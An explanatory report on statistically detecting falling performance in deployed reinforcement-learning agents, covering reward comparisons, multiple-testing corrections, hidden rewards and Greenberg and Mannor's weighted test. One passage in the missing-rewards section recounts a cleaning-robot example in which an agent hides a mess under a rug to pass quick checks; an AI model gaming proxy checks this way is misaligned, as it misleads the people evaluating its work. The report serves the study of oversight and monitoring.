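# Detecting falling performance in deployed reinforcement learning agents when rewards may no longer be observed

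## Rewards, frozen policies and statistical alarms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to train programs that play games or control robots. Once training is over and the agent is deployed, its operators want to know if it starts to do worse, and falling rewards are the most direct sign of that. Rewards also vary by chance, so operators need a statistical test to tell a real decline from bad luck.

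### A delivery robot and its score

Take a small wheeled robot that carries parcels from a depot to nearby houses. Once a second it reads its state: its position, its battery charge and whatever obstacles its camera picks up. It then chooses an action, which here means a speed and a steering angle. The reward for that second is −0.1 for the time used, a further −5 if the robot bumps into something, and +100 when the parcel reaches the right door. One trip is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over the trip is the return:

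G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps. A clean delivery in 200 seconds earns 100 − 20 = 80, and the same trip with one bump earns 75.

The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. In practice the policy is often a neural network, and training consists of running many trips and changing the network's parameters to increase returns. Some of those trips go badly because the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what reward they bring. Deployment is the period after training, when the robot delivers real parcels. The textbook defines the environment as everything the agent interacts with. Under that definition, the environment includes the robot's own motors, wheels and sensors, so a worn motor counts as a change in the environment.

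### Why a frozen policy can get worse

Trying unfamiliar actions is much less acceptable on a crowded pavement than in a simulator, so engineers often freeze the policy before deployment. Its parameters stop changing, and the robot runs the same policy that passed the tests. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) addresses this stage, in which operators can watch the agent but have little or no freedom to alter it. Greenberg and Mannor note that training may take millions of episodes, while a monitor should often notice a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure within less than one. In a plain-language summary of that work, Greenberg cites automatic insulin injection and autonomous driving as cases where nobody should modify the agent in use. An alarm in those cases would transfer the patient to a doctor's care or the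 car to a human driver.

A frozen policy's performance can still fall because its hardware and surroundings change. Brakes wear, the weather turns into something the training never covered, or the operator sends the machine to a new district. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), a policy that performed almost perfectly under normal conditions dropped to a success rate close to zero after either a bias in the motors or an offset in the sensors that measure joint angles, though neither fault changed the policy itself. The delivery robot would do no better if its steering pulled to the left and its network kept issuing commands for wheels that run straight.

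*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning instead of running frozen policies. It gives the example of an industrial arm that repeats one task while its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. The paper concedes that some deployments do not need continual learning, and that a failing sensor can corrupt the data the agent learns from. Continual learning would still require rewards, since reinforcement learning uses them at every update.

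### Change and harm

An anomaly is any departure from the training conditions, whether or not it is harmful. A deterioration is a fall in the agent's expected reward, meaning its average reward over very many episodes. Monitoring systems often test for one when the operator wants to know about the other.

Suppose the council repaints every kerb on the route bright orange. The camera images no longer resemble any in the training data, and a detector of unusual images would rightly report an anomaly. But if the robot steers by the shape of the kerb and ignores its colour, its returns stay at 80 and nobody needs to do anything. A change can even improve performance. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pole in a simulated balancing task, the average reward could go up.

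A fall in performance is harder to spot when nothing looks different beforehand. *RoboAda* (2026) describes tests in which a frozen policy had to move a robot arm carrying an extra load of 35 newtons, about the weight of 3.6 kilograms, or with one joint at 80% of its normal torque. The policy planned the right route but ran out of time before finishing it, after 280 steps with the load and 520 with the weak joint. An adaptive method finished in 167 and 217 steps. A frozen policy's expected reward can fall only if its environment changes, but none of the physical changes in the study was visible before the robot moved. A monitor that checked only the opening camera image would therefore have found nothing unusual.

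Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, make the same distinction between benign and harmful shifts for prediction models. In one of their examples, the share of cases belonging to one class drops from 70% to 30%, but a model that separates the two classes well continues to do so. They argue for ignoring such shifts because unnecessary alarms delay the work and cost money. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, agree that anomalies need not be dangerous, but also give a reason to watch for them. A self-driving car whose only goal is to get from one place to another might pass the first signs of a forest fire without losing any reward, but its operator would still want to know about the fire. Anomaly detection is therefore useful in its own right, but it cannot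 determine whether the agent is performing worse.

### Testing the robot's returns

Suppose that the robot's returns normally average 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the last 25 trips averaged 76. A hypothesis test assumes that performance has not fallen (the null hypothesis) and calculates how low the average of 25 trips could fall by chance. If the trips are independent, this average has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2. On the usual bell-curve approximation, only 5% of such averages fall below 80 − 1.645 × 2 = 76.7, so a test with that threshold raises an alarm at 76. Its significance level is 5%, meaning that it raises an alarm in 5% of cases when the robot is fine.

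The probability that the robot is healthy once the alarm has gone off depends on that 5%, on how often robots of this kind break down, and on how well the test detects a real fault, so it need not be 5%.

The test's power is the probability that it detects a real deterioration. If the robot's true average has dropped to 75, the 25-trip test detects the drop about 80% of the time. If the average has dropped only to 78, the test detects it about 26% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that performance has not fallen. Reaching 80% power for the smaller drop would take roughly 155 trips. Waiting for more trips increases the detection delay, the time between the start of the change and the alarm.

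An operator may not care about a loss of two points at all. Podkopaev and Ramdas write a tolerance into the hypotheses for this reason. They work with a model's expected loss, so in terms of the robot's returns the signs turn round:

null hypothesis: μ_deployment ≥ μ_reference − ε

alternative: μ_deployment < μ_reference − ε

Here μ is the expected return and ε is the largest fall the operator will tolerate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets up its problem in much the same way. It measures performance against nominal conditions in which the model is known to work satisfactorily, limits false alarms, and seeks the shortest time to detection.

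### Why repeated testing needs a correction

The chance of at least one false alarm grows as a monitor repeats its test. Suppose the operator tests the robot once a week, each time on 25 new trips. A healthy robot passes any one test with probability 0.95, so it passes 20 independent tests with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The chance of at least one false alarm in those 20 weeks is therefore 64%. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018) calculate in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* that the chance rises to 99.4% with 100 tests.

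Medical statisticians know well that running many significance tests can produce false positives. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a note in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how researchers randomly split 1,073 old records of heart patients into two "treatment" groups that had nothing to do with the patients' actual care. Overall survival did not differ significantly between the groups. But when the researchers divided the patients further by the state of their hearts, they found a significant difference in one subgroup.

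The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 20 weekly tests, the level becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the robot's alarm threshold falls from 76.7 to 74.4. This keeps the chance of any false alarm over the 20 weeks to about 5%. But for a drop to 75, the power of each weekly test falls from about 80% to 38%, and the average detection delay rises from 31 trips to 66.

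An operator would rather check after every trip, using the latest 25. Consecutive tests then share 24 trips, so the simple formula for independent tests no longer applies. Bonferroni's limit still holds, but Greenberg and Mannor call it extremely conservative in such cases, because it counts each test as a wholly new chance of error. Some correction is still needed, however. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of data with a constant mean and computed a standard lower confidence bound for that mean, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had the intended error rate when it was checked once. When they recomputed it after each new observation, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

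The operator therefore cares about the false alarm rate, which is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm in a stated period when performance has not fallen. Greenberg and Mannor set theirs at 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. For a robot making 40 trips a day, 5% per 50 trips means about one false alarm every 25 days. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers, and Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to a monitor that raises too many false alarms.

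### Where the reference comes from

The calculation depends on the figure of 80, which has to come from reference data, meaning rewards recorded from the frozen policy under normal conditions before deployment. A reward comparison is a statistical test of whether rewards in deployment are lower than these. The training software's log is unsuitable as a reference, although Müller and colleagues' shorthand, comparing rewards from train and test time, could be read that way. Suppose the robot's returns rose from 10 to 80 during training and averaged 50 over all of training. A deployed robot whose returns had fallen to 60 would seem to have improved when compared with the log, even though it had lost a quarter of its score.

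Using only the best stretch of the log causes the opposite error. Engineers tend to keep the version of the policy that scored highest, and some of that score was luck. The same policy will on average do a little worse when it runs again, so a monitor with the lucky score as its baseline would report a decline even when the robot is working normally. The sound procedure is to freeze the policy first and then record new episodes for the baseline.

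Those episodes should also come from the conditions, and preferably the machine, that the operator means to monitor. *Physical Atari* (2026) took policies that had learned for six hours on one robot body and ran them on a second, identically built body. The policies performed measurably better on the original body in all six games. A manufacturer that recorded reference data only on its prototype could therefore expect some of the robots it sold to look faulty from the first day.

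The amount of reference data also matters. With 100 reference trips, the robot's average of 80 is uncertain by about one point, half the uncertainty of the 25-trip average being tested. With 10,000 trips, the reference average is uncertain by only a tenth of a point. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes per task, partly because their test also uses how rewards vary within an episode. In a simulated running task, though, they got reasonable results from 300. A developer can usually collect that many episodes before release, while the equipment for scoring the agent is still in place.

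Comparing rewards also requires rewards from deployment. Müller and colleagues think it more realistic to assume there are none, because scoring an agent's actions often takes human supervision or costly external monitoring.

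## Why a reward seen in training can be missing in deployment

Researchers first studied missing rewards as a problem in training, because someone has to score an agent many times before it learns anything useful. The problem can be worse in deployment, when the people and instruments that scored the agent may no longer be there.

### Rewards too expensive to give every time

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so engineers use quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides a mess under the rug does well on these checks but badly on the real objective. The paper calls the problem of training an agent well with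 only a little careful scoring "scalable supervision" or "scalable oversight".

One version of the problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance still depends on the rewards from all of them. The agent can ignore the unscored episodes, but then it learns very slowly. Amodei and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. As a simple first experiment, they propose revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a pole-balancing task and testing whether the agent learns almost as fast as usual.

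The delivery robot's operator is in a similar position, because a collision does as much damage whether or not the trip is observed. But the 2016 proposal assumes that some true rewards keep arriving, and in deployment there may be none.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, put a price on observing the reward. At each step the agent chooses an action and also decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the resulting reward. It tries to maximise

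Σ (Rₜ − c·Qₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise. Rewards that it does not see still count. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, in which the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them takes expensive medical tests. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, emphasise the human labour that goes into constructing rewards.

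In the simplest case, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. Its best strategy is to pay to see the reward for a number of steps and then stop, after which it sees no rewards for the rest of its run. An agent that declines to pay at one step knows no more at the next and has one fewer step in which to use anything it might learn. If the information was not worth paying for before, it cannot be worth paying for now.

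This reasoning depends on the averages staying the same. If a motor wears out, the rewards bought earlier came from a robot in better condition, and it may be worth paying for new ones. A company that budgeted for scoring on the assumption that the environment was fixed would stop measuring once the robot had learned its job, and would have no money set aside to detect a later decline.

### Four reasons for a missing reward

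In 2022, Müller and colleagues compared the absence of rewards in deployment to scalable supervision. They accept that comparing rewards statistically works well if rewards are available and the operator cares only about deterioration, but they exclude that case from their subject. They don't count how many deployed systems have rewards and how many lack them. They name two obstacles to observing rewards, the need for human supervision and costly monitoring equipment. Rewards can also be missing because outcomes arrive late or because graders work only on training problems.

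Human judgement is hard to replace in tasks such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation, where success depends on ideas like safety and enjoyment. But keeping a person on call costs money, and Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent may act much faster than a person can score it. Developers of language models partly avoid this problem in training by using a preference model, a second program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *Constitutional AI* (2022) notes that the reward then comes from this model and not from immediate human oversight. A developer could keep running the preference model in deployment to score every answer, but each score would be a prediction of human opinion, and the scores could stay high while real users became less satisfied.

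A reward can be missing in deployment because the instruments that measure it exist only in the laboratory or the simulator. A simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can register each bump and check that the delivery robot has reached the right door. On a real street, the robot needs a working bump sensor and somebody to confirm the delivery. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions hardware failures, instruments that cover only part of an area and supervisors who are never available in the evening.

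Some parts of a reward may remain observable when others are missing. An operator can still compute the penalty of 0.1 per second from the robot's clock, even if nobody confirms the delivery that earns +100. A robot that dumped its parcel at the first kerb after 20 seconds would show a loss of 2 points, while a proper delivery would show a loss of 20. An operator who tested only the time penalty would conclude that the robot had improved.

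Some outcomes take days or months to appear, as the effect of a medical treatment often does. Krueger and colleagues assume that a reward arrives as soon as the agent requests it, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Late rewards can still support a comparison, but they delay detection.

The remaining cause affects language models trained on problems with checkable answers. In training, a program computes the reward by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or by running the model's code against prepared tests. Users usually ask questions for which nobody has stored an answer or written tests, so the program can't compute a reward. The developer can rerun the old problems, which would reveal a damaged copy of the model. But a frozen model will score about the same on them however much its users' questions have changed.

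### A reward that exists but stays hidden

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes missing rewards in a general mathematical form. A Markov decision process is the standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The monitored version adds a second process that controls whether the agent sees the reward. The paper calls this process the monitor, but this report calls it the "reward monitor" to avoid confusion with an alarm system.

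Take a household robot that receives feedback from its owner. Each step goes as follows:

1. The robot acts on its surroundings, for example by washing a dish or spilling water. The environment generates a reward, rᵉ, for that action.
2. The reward monitor has a state of its own, such as whether the owner is at home. The robot may also take a monitoring action, such as asking the owner to look.
3. The robot receives either the value of rᵉ or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".
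4. The robot also receives a monitoring reward, rᵐ. This is often a cost, such as −0.2 for asking.

The robot's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including every rᵉ that it did not see:

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and gives later rewards less weight.

The symbol ⊥ means that a reward is missing, which is different from a reward of zero. Parisi and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of nine cells, some of which carried a penalty of 10 points. When the learning program treated missing rewards as zeros, the agent walked over the penalty cells with monitoring switched off. The same mistake in a deployment log could distort a reward comparison in either direction. If the delivery robot's software writes 0 when nobody confirms a parcel, a clean trip worth 80 appears as −20 and may cause a false alarm. If it writes 0 when the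 bump sensor is broken, a trip with one bump appears as 80 instead of 75, so the log leaves out a real loss of 5 points.

The framework assumes that the task stays the same when the supervisor leaves. In Kazemipour and colleagues' formulation, a supervisor who was present would still give the same rewards. Spilled water, for example, is just as undesirable when the owner is out, even if it dries before anyone comes home. The assumption is reasonable in that case, but less reasonable over several years. *Position* observes that goals can change after deployment, as regulations and the priorities of the people responsible change. If a council lowers the speed limit for pavement robots, the old reward for fast deliveries no longer describes good performance, and neither does a reference average based on it.

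Most work on this framework also assumes a truthful reward monitor, which shows either the correct reward or nothing. A worn sensor that reports wrong values violates that assumption and may be harder to notice than one that has stopped working.

### When no amount of data is enough

An agent can still learn the best policy if, under some circumstances, it sees each reward often enough, but not if a reward that matters to its choice always stays hidden. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent never sees the result of going left, so its data would look the same whether the chest or the second snake were there, yet the best action would differ. Researchers call such a problem unsolvable. A problem is hopeless in the strict sense if every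 policy would be the best one under some set of rewards that fits the data, as happens when the agent never observes any reward.

The same reasoning applies to a deployment monitor. Suppose that worn suspension on the delivery robot starts to break the contents of parcels, and that customers' complaints, the only source of the penalty, no longer reach the operator. If the robot's positions, battery readings and camera images follow the same distribution as before, any alarm based on them will go off equally often whether or not the contents are breaking. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% would then have a power of 5%, no better than raising alarms at random. Detectors that use states and actions can do better only if the harmful change also affects what they measure. Estimates of a missing reward similarly require a link between the reward and the data still observed.

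A learning agent also cannot use a reward it never sees to correct a mistaken estimate. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. The agent must press a button, which carries a penalty, before it can see what either coin is worth. Many learning methods start with high estimates for untried actions and lower them when the observed rewards are lower. If the agent does not press the button, its estimates for both coins stay equally high, so it keeps taking the nearer, smaller one.

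Kazemipour and colleagues instead assume the worst about any reward that the agent has never seen. In some training episodes, the agent searches for rewards that might still become visible, and in the others it follows the best policy under the worst-case assumption. In one test grid, where certain cells carried a hidden penalty of 10 points, the new method learned to avoid those cells, while the best earlier algorithm kept visiting them. The new method did better on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. However, its caution makes the agent give up the treasure chest in worlds where going left would have led to it.

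The method also worked when the reward monitor revealed only 5% of rewards, but learning took much longer. The theoretical limit on the number of poor decisions grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. An operator who scores trips at random faces a similar delay. If the delivery robot makes 40 trips a day and the operator scores 5% of them, collecting 25 returns takes 12.5 days instead of 15 hours.

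### The plant-watering robot

The worst-case method keeps a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible when there are too many to list. Neural networks avoid this problem by applying what they learn in one state to similar ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether such generalization could also fill in missing rewards. Their simulated robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants, all dry at the start. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. An episode lasts 100 steps, each with a 5% chance that one plant becomes drier.

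In the first experiment, the robot could request the reward for its current step, at a penalty of 0.2. One version trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward from the state and action, and used the predictions in place of missing rewards. It soon stopped requesting rewards and came close to the best possible return. A second version counted missing rewards as zero and kept requesting the reward at every step. A third discarded steps with missing rewards and learned to request the reward whenever it watered a plant. These results are averages over ten training runs.

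In the second experiment, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing in the data rules out different rewards on the right. The robot still watered plants properly in both halves. The reward model's mean squared error on hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error on visible ones, so it predicted both about equally well.

The model succeeded because plants on the right followed the same rules as plants on the left. The third experiment added four cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 point for watering them. The robot never saw that penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The error ratio rose above 2 billion, largely because its denominator, the model's error on visible rewards, was almost zero. Predicting +1 when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4. The failure is still serious in practice,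 because a monitor that relied on this reward model would have recorded good returns while the robot was damaging the cacti.

The last experiment let the robot see the results of watering both plants and cacti, then added unfamiliar plants to the unmonitored half. The researchers trained 500 reward models on the same visible rewards. They drew ten models at a time and improved the policy using either the average of the worst five or the single worst one. Models that predict similar rewards for familiar plants can predict different rewards for new ones, so this procedure discourages actions with uncertain rewards. Without it, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about 4.0 times per episode on average over 30 training runs (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0). With the cautious policies, it watered that type about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than before. The robot still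 could not find out whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

These experiments show that a reward learned in one setting can sometimes replace a missing reward in another. However, they were run in simulation and concerned how an agent should learn. None tested whether predicted rewards could be used to detect a drop in a frozen policy's performance.

### Systems that keep their rewards

Many commercial agents still receive rewards after deployment because customers generate them by using the service. *Position* calls this "measurable deployment". Recommendation systems record what people watch or click, ride-sharing companies know which rides were completed, and coding assistants log which suggestions programmers accept. The paper bases its case for continual learning on this information, arguing that there is little justification for leaving it unused.

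One of its examples is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version, collect users' responses and prepare the next update. The system showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Another example is a system that the ride-sharing company Lyft introduced in 2021, which learns from the results of matching drivers with riders. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Its developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and Lyft tested it extensively before the global launch.

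The argument in *Position* applies only where a reward remains available, so it does not contradict Müller and colleagues about systems whose reward is no longer available. It holds best for services such as code completion and ride matching, which record outcomes automatically and soon after each decision, and where one poor decision usually does little harm. The assumption that rewards are absent suits household robots, treatments whose effects take months to appear, and language models that answer open-ended questions.

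Even when a reward is available, it may be one of the easily collected signals that Amodei and colleagues warned about. A programmer can accept a line of code that contains a bug, and the acceptance still counts as a success. Continual learning also makes rewards harder to compare, because a policy that changes every two hours has little time to build up its own reference data. The operator has to compare each version with an earlier one or with a fixed minimum standard.

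Designers partly control whether a system has rewards in deployment. The delivery company could ask customers to confirm on their phones that each parcel arrived, which would restore the largest part of the robot's reward whenever a customer replied.

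## 2020 to 2021: a test that uses how rewards vary within an episode

The comparison of the delivery robot's 25 trips used only the return from each trip and ignored when the rewards arrived. Greenberg and Mannor showed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021 that this can discard most of the evidence. Their test, for operators who still receive rewards in deployment, gives more weight to the steps at which a healthy agent's rewards vary least, and it can raise an alarm before an episode ends. They circulated an earlier version of the work in 2020 as *Drift Detection in Episodic Data*.

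### The tests available by 2020

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from industrial quality control. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and the International Organization for Standardization describes how to set one up in ISO's *Control charts* (2021). The chart keeps a running score of how far recent observations have fallen short. The software company JMP gives the version for a downward shift, in which the score starts at S₀ = 0 and changes with each observation xₜ:

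Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − (zₜ + k)), where zₜ = (xₜ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation under normal conditions, and the chart signals a shift when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the size, in standard deviations, of the shift one wants to detect quickly.

The delivery robot's returns average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, so an operator who wants to detect a fall of 10 points would choose k = 0.5. After trips with returns of 70, 65, 78 and 60, the score would be 0.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 2.7. If the returns are independent and normally distributed, a healthy robot makes about 930 trips between false alarms when the limit is h = 5. The chart takes about 10 trips on average to detect a fall to 70, and about 38 to detect a fall to 75.

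Harold Hotelling's test of 1931 treats an episode of T steps as a list of T rewards. It needs two things from the reference data. One is the mean vector μ₀, the list of average rewards at each step. The other is the covariance matrix Σ₀, a table with T rows and T columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of the reward at each step, and the entry in row i and column j is the covariance between steps i and j, which is positive if their rewards tend to be high or low together. For K new episodes with average rewards x̄, Hotelling's statistic is

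K (x̄ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x̄ − μ₀)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row and Σ₀⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. The statistic grows when the average at any step moves in either direction, so an improvement can set off the alarm as easily as a decline. Greenberg and Mannor blame this generality for the test's low power against declines.

The most common method in reinforcement learning was to compare mean returns, treating each episode as a single observation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer did this in a 2019 guide to comparing learning algorithms.

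Researchers had also built detectors specifically for reinforcement learning. *Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) pauses training every 30 episodes, runs the current policy for 20 more, and compares each of those returns with each return from earlier saved versions. If the current policy has the higher return in fewer than 10% of the pairs against any earlier version, *Ctrl-Z* restores the version that beats it by the widest margin.

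In *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020) also monitor a policy that is still learning. Their detector, NSD-RL, compares two batches of episodes from different stages of learning. It reweights both batches to estimate how the same policy would have performed in each, tests whether the estimates differ, and feeds the result into a CUSUM score. In simulations, the average detection delay was between 3.7 and 4.8 learning steps of 100 episodes each, or roughly 370 to 480 episodes.

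Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to estimate how much reward an agent should have collected by the time it reaches a given state. For example, it can learn how much battery charge a small drone should have used since its last recharge, given where the drone is now. If the actual amount is far from the estimate, that suggests a fault, and the drone can make this check without storing a log of its journey. Zhang and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and say that simple heuristics would do better on the tasks they tested.

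### Why single rewards break the usual assumptions

Standard CUSUM assumes that observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Rewards within an episode rarely satisfy either condition. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from a frozen policy in HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-dimensional animal has to run as fast as possible. The variance of the rewards kept changing throughout the episode. Correlations between rewards lasted for hundreds of steps, and their strength depended on when in the episode the two steps occurred as well as how far apart they were.

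When the mean reward changes within an episode, a healthy agent can look faulty. The delivery robot loses 0.1 points per second until it earns 100 at the door, so its reward over a 200-second trip averages +0.4 points per second. A monitor that compared the first 100 seconds with that average would report a decline on every trip.

Correlation causes false alarms because correlated rewards carry less information than independent ones. Suppose a monitor averages 25 rewards, and every pair of them has a correlation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the average is then 2.4 times what it would be if the rewards were independent. A test that assumes independence and is designed for a 5% false alarm probability would raise a false alarm about 25% of the time.

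Summing the rewards over each whole episode avoids both problems if the episodes are independent. But the operator must then wait for an episode to end, and the sum gives very noisy steps the same weight as very steady ones.

### Weighting each step

Greenberg and Mannor define an episodic signal as a series of rewards made up of independent episodes, each with the same joint distribution over its T steps. Rewards within an episode can depend on each other in any way. If one episode's rewards have mean vector μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, then the mean vector μ of a whole record repeats μ₀ once per episode. The record's covariance matrix Σ has copies of Σ₀ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because rewards from different episodes are uncorrelated. If the record stops partway through an episode, the last copies of μ₀ and Σ₀ are cut to fit, so the test can run at any step.

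The uniform-degradation hypothesis is that every step loses the same amount:

null hypothesis: the means are μ₀ and the covariances are Σ₀

alternative: the means are μ₀ − ε·1 and the covariances are still Σ₀, for some ε ≥ ε₀ > 0

Here 1 in "ε·1" stands for a column of ones, so the same ε comes off each step, and ε₀ is the smallest fall of interest. A rise in a fixed running cost would have this effect. The test statistic is a weighted sum of all the recorded rewards, X:

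s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

The monitor raises an alarm when s falls below a threshold. Each reward's weight is the sum of its row in the inverse matrix. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the weight is one divided by the variance at that step. This is why Greenberg and Mannor (2021) describe steps with small variance as more informative in the slides for their talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL*.

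Suppose an episode has two steps with uncorrelated rewards. The reward variance is 1 at the first step and 100 at the second, and the weights are 1 and 0.01. The reward at each step then falls by 0.2, and the operator tests 100 episodes at the 5% level.

With the plain mean, each return falls by 0.4. Each return has a standard deviation of √(1 + 100) ≈ 10.05, so the average of 100 returns has a standard deviation of about 1.005. The fall is only 0.40 standard deviations of that average, and the test detects it about 11% of the time. With the weights, each episode's score falls by 0.2 × 1.01 = 0.202 and has a standard deviation of √1.01 ≈ 1.005. For the average score over 100 episodes, the fall is 2.01 standard deviations, and the test detects it about 64% of the time. Almost all of the weighted test's power comes from the first step, where the noise is low.

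Hotelling's test also uses the covariance matrix, and on this example it detects the fall about 42% of the time. Its disadvantage against the weighted test grows with the length of the episode, because it allows for a separate change at each step. With 40 steps and the same total evidence of a uniform fall, its power would be about 12%, while the weighted test's would still be 64%.

Correlation can make a weight negative. If the two steps in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become about 1.27 and −0.05. A high reward at the second step suggests that luck also raised the reward at the first, so the test subtracts a small fraction of the second reward to correct for it. The weighted test's power rises to about 71%, while the plain mean's power falls to 10%.

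### Why these weights are optimal for normal data

The likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses explain the data by dividing the probability density of the data under the null hypothesis by their density under the alternative. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a test that raises an alarm when this ratio is low has at least as much power as any other test with the same false alarm probability.

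Suppose that the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution and that the operator knows the size of the fall, ε. The density of X under the null hypothesis is proportional to

exp(−½ (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ))

and under the alternative μ − ε·1 takes the place of μ. Taking twice the logarithm of the ratio cancels most of the terms and leaves

2ε · 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ) + ε² · 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ 1

The second term doesn't depend on the data, and the first depends on the data only through the weighted sum s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X. The ratio is therefore low exactly when s is low, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

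In practice the operator does not know ε, but the weights do not depend on it, so the same test is the most powerful for a fall of any size. Greenberg and Mannor prove this by inserting into the ratio the value of ε that best fits the data, subject to ε ≥ ε₀, and showing that the ratio still rises whenever s does. The test therefore has an advantage over CUSUM, which needs a value of k for a particular size of change.

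The proof covers a single test on a fixed amount of data, so it does not show that repeating the test during deployment gives the shortest possible detection delay.

### How much power the weights add

Real rewards are often far from normal, and without normality the test may no longer be optimal. Greenberg and Mannor prove that it still has at least as much power as the plain mean against a uniform fall when the number of episodes is large. The sum of many independent episodes is approximately normal even if single rewards are not. To keep the comparison informative as the number of episodes K grows, they let the fall per step shrink as ε/√K, since both tests would eventually detect a fall of fixed size. The power then approaches

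plain mean: Φ(q + εT / √(1ᵀ Σ₀ 1))

weighted test: Φ(q + ε √(1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x, and q is −1.645 for a test at the 5% level. In the two-step example, a fall of 0.2 over 100 episodes corresponds to ε = 0.2 × √100 = 2, and the formulas give 11% and 64% again.

The second term inside the brackets is G times as large for the weighted test, where

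G² = (1ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ 1)(1ᵀ Σ₀ 1) / T²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that G² is at least 1. Because that term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the plain mean needs G² times as many episodes as the weighted test for the same power. In the example, G² = 1.01 × 101 / 4 ≈ 25.5, so the plain mean would need about 2,550 episodes to match the weighted test's power with 100.

Greenberg and Mannor also write G² in terms of the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_T of Σ₀, as 1 plus a weighted sum of the squared differences (λᵢ − λⱼ)². The eigenvalues are the variances of the rewards along independent directions. If rewards at different steps are uncorrelated, these are the variances of the rewards at each step. The advantage therefore tends to be large when some directions are much noisier than others.

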